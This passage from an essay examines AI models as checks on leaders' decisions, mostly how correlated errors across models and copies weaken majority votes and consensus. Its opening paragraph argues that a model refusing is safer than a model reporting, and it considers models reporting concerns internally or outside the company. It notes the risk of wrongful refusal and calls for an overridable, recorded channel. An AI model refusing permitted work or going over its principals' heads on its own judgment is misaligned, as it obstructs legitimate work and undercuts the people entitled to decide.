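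Refusing seems safer than reporting, because a mistaken refusal usually causes only a delay while a person does the task or explains it. Models could also report concerns inside the company. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how internal reports from employees can correct misunderstandings without the drawbacks of public disclosure, and cites the view that going outside the company becomes reasonable when nobody responds. A model's reports should probably go to a board committee or an auditor, and the chief executive shouldn't be able to switch the channel off. But a model that refuses wrongly could obstruct a good decision everywhere at once, much as the Bureau of Ordnance obstructed Sims. A leader therefore needs a way to overrule the model that leaves a record others can see.

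### How often models make the same mistake

Even a model that is free to object can object only to mistakes it recognizes. When people work on a project, one may notice a mistake that the others miss. AI models are less likely to catch each other's mistakes because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

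Later studies mostly find the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Some of this overlap may come from wrong answers that would also tempt people. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

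In the earlier committee example, a majority of three independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time is right 89.6 percent of the time. If all three share one judgment on 60 percent of questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right only 83.8 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.896).

| How often the judges share one judgment | Majority of three is right | Majority of a very large number is right | Three who all agree are right |
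|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 89.6% | Almost 100% | 98.5% |
| 60% of the time | 83.8% | 88% | 84.8% |
| Always | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last column is probably the most important for a leader. Three independent judges who agree are almost certainly right, but when they often share a judgment, their agreement is less than 5 percentage points more reliable than one judge's verdict. The 60 percent in this example makes the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.6, which is close to what researchers have measured in some of the best recent models. It is a different measure from Kim and colleagues' figure, which counts only cases where both models are wrong.

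### Many copies of one model

A leader who consults many copies of one model gets little more than a single opinion. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's theory of committees to include shared errors and tests it on 28 models. Errors from repeated runs of the same model were typically almost perfectly correlated, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run.

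Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of up to 30 copies of a small model estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. If the copies' errors had been independent and not biased in a common direction, the reduction would have been at least 74 percent. Letting the copies debate removed 93 percent of their disagreement but left their shared error about the same. A leader watching such a debate would see a consensus form and might well feel reassured. Larger models would probably make smaller errors, but adding copies still couldn't remove a mistake that every copy makes.

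The same problem affects informal checks. In the earlier example, 100 people each had a 5 percent chance of exposing a mistake, so at least one of them was almost certain to expose it. If 100 copies of one model replaced them and always made the same judgment, the chance of exposing the mistake would fall to 5 percent.

### Models from several developers

Using several developers' models helps, but less than their different names suggest. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

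n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found that they were worth about two independent votes. The comparable figure for people was four to six. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. In one test each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different developers erred about as similarly as models from the same one.

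A majority vote among models also doesn't reliably beat the best single model. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model was right 90.5 percent of the time. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems difficult medical cases, and all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, so a hospital that consulted all of them would have been very confident in a wrong reading.

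Choosing models that differ from one another may help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models and found that pairs whose writing differed more in structure shared fewer failures, though the link was modest. Hossain and colleagues roughly doubled the effective number of judges by adding five weaker models to six strong ones. But in one of their two tests, the mixed group was less accurate than the three strongest models alone, because independent judges help only if they are also reasonably accurate.

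A second developer's model can still expose the first model's favoritism toward its maker, but it is much less useful when both models have learned the same mistaken belief from similar data. Majority voting is also a poor way to use several models. For 98.4 percent of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the correct answer was often available even when the majority missed it. A leader would do better to treat any disagreement as a reason to investigate and give the question to someone who can check the facts directly, as Jiang could by asking his colleagues how many patients they had.
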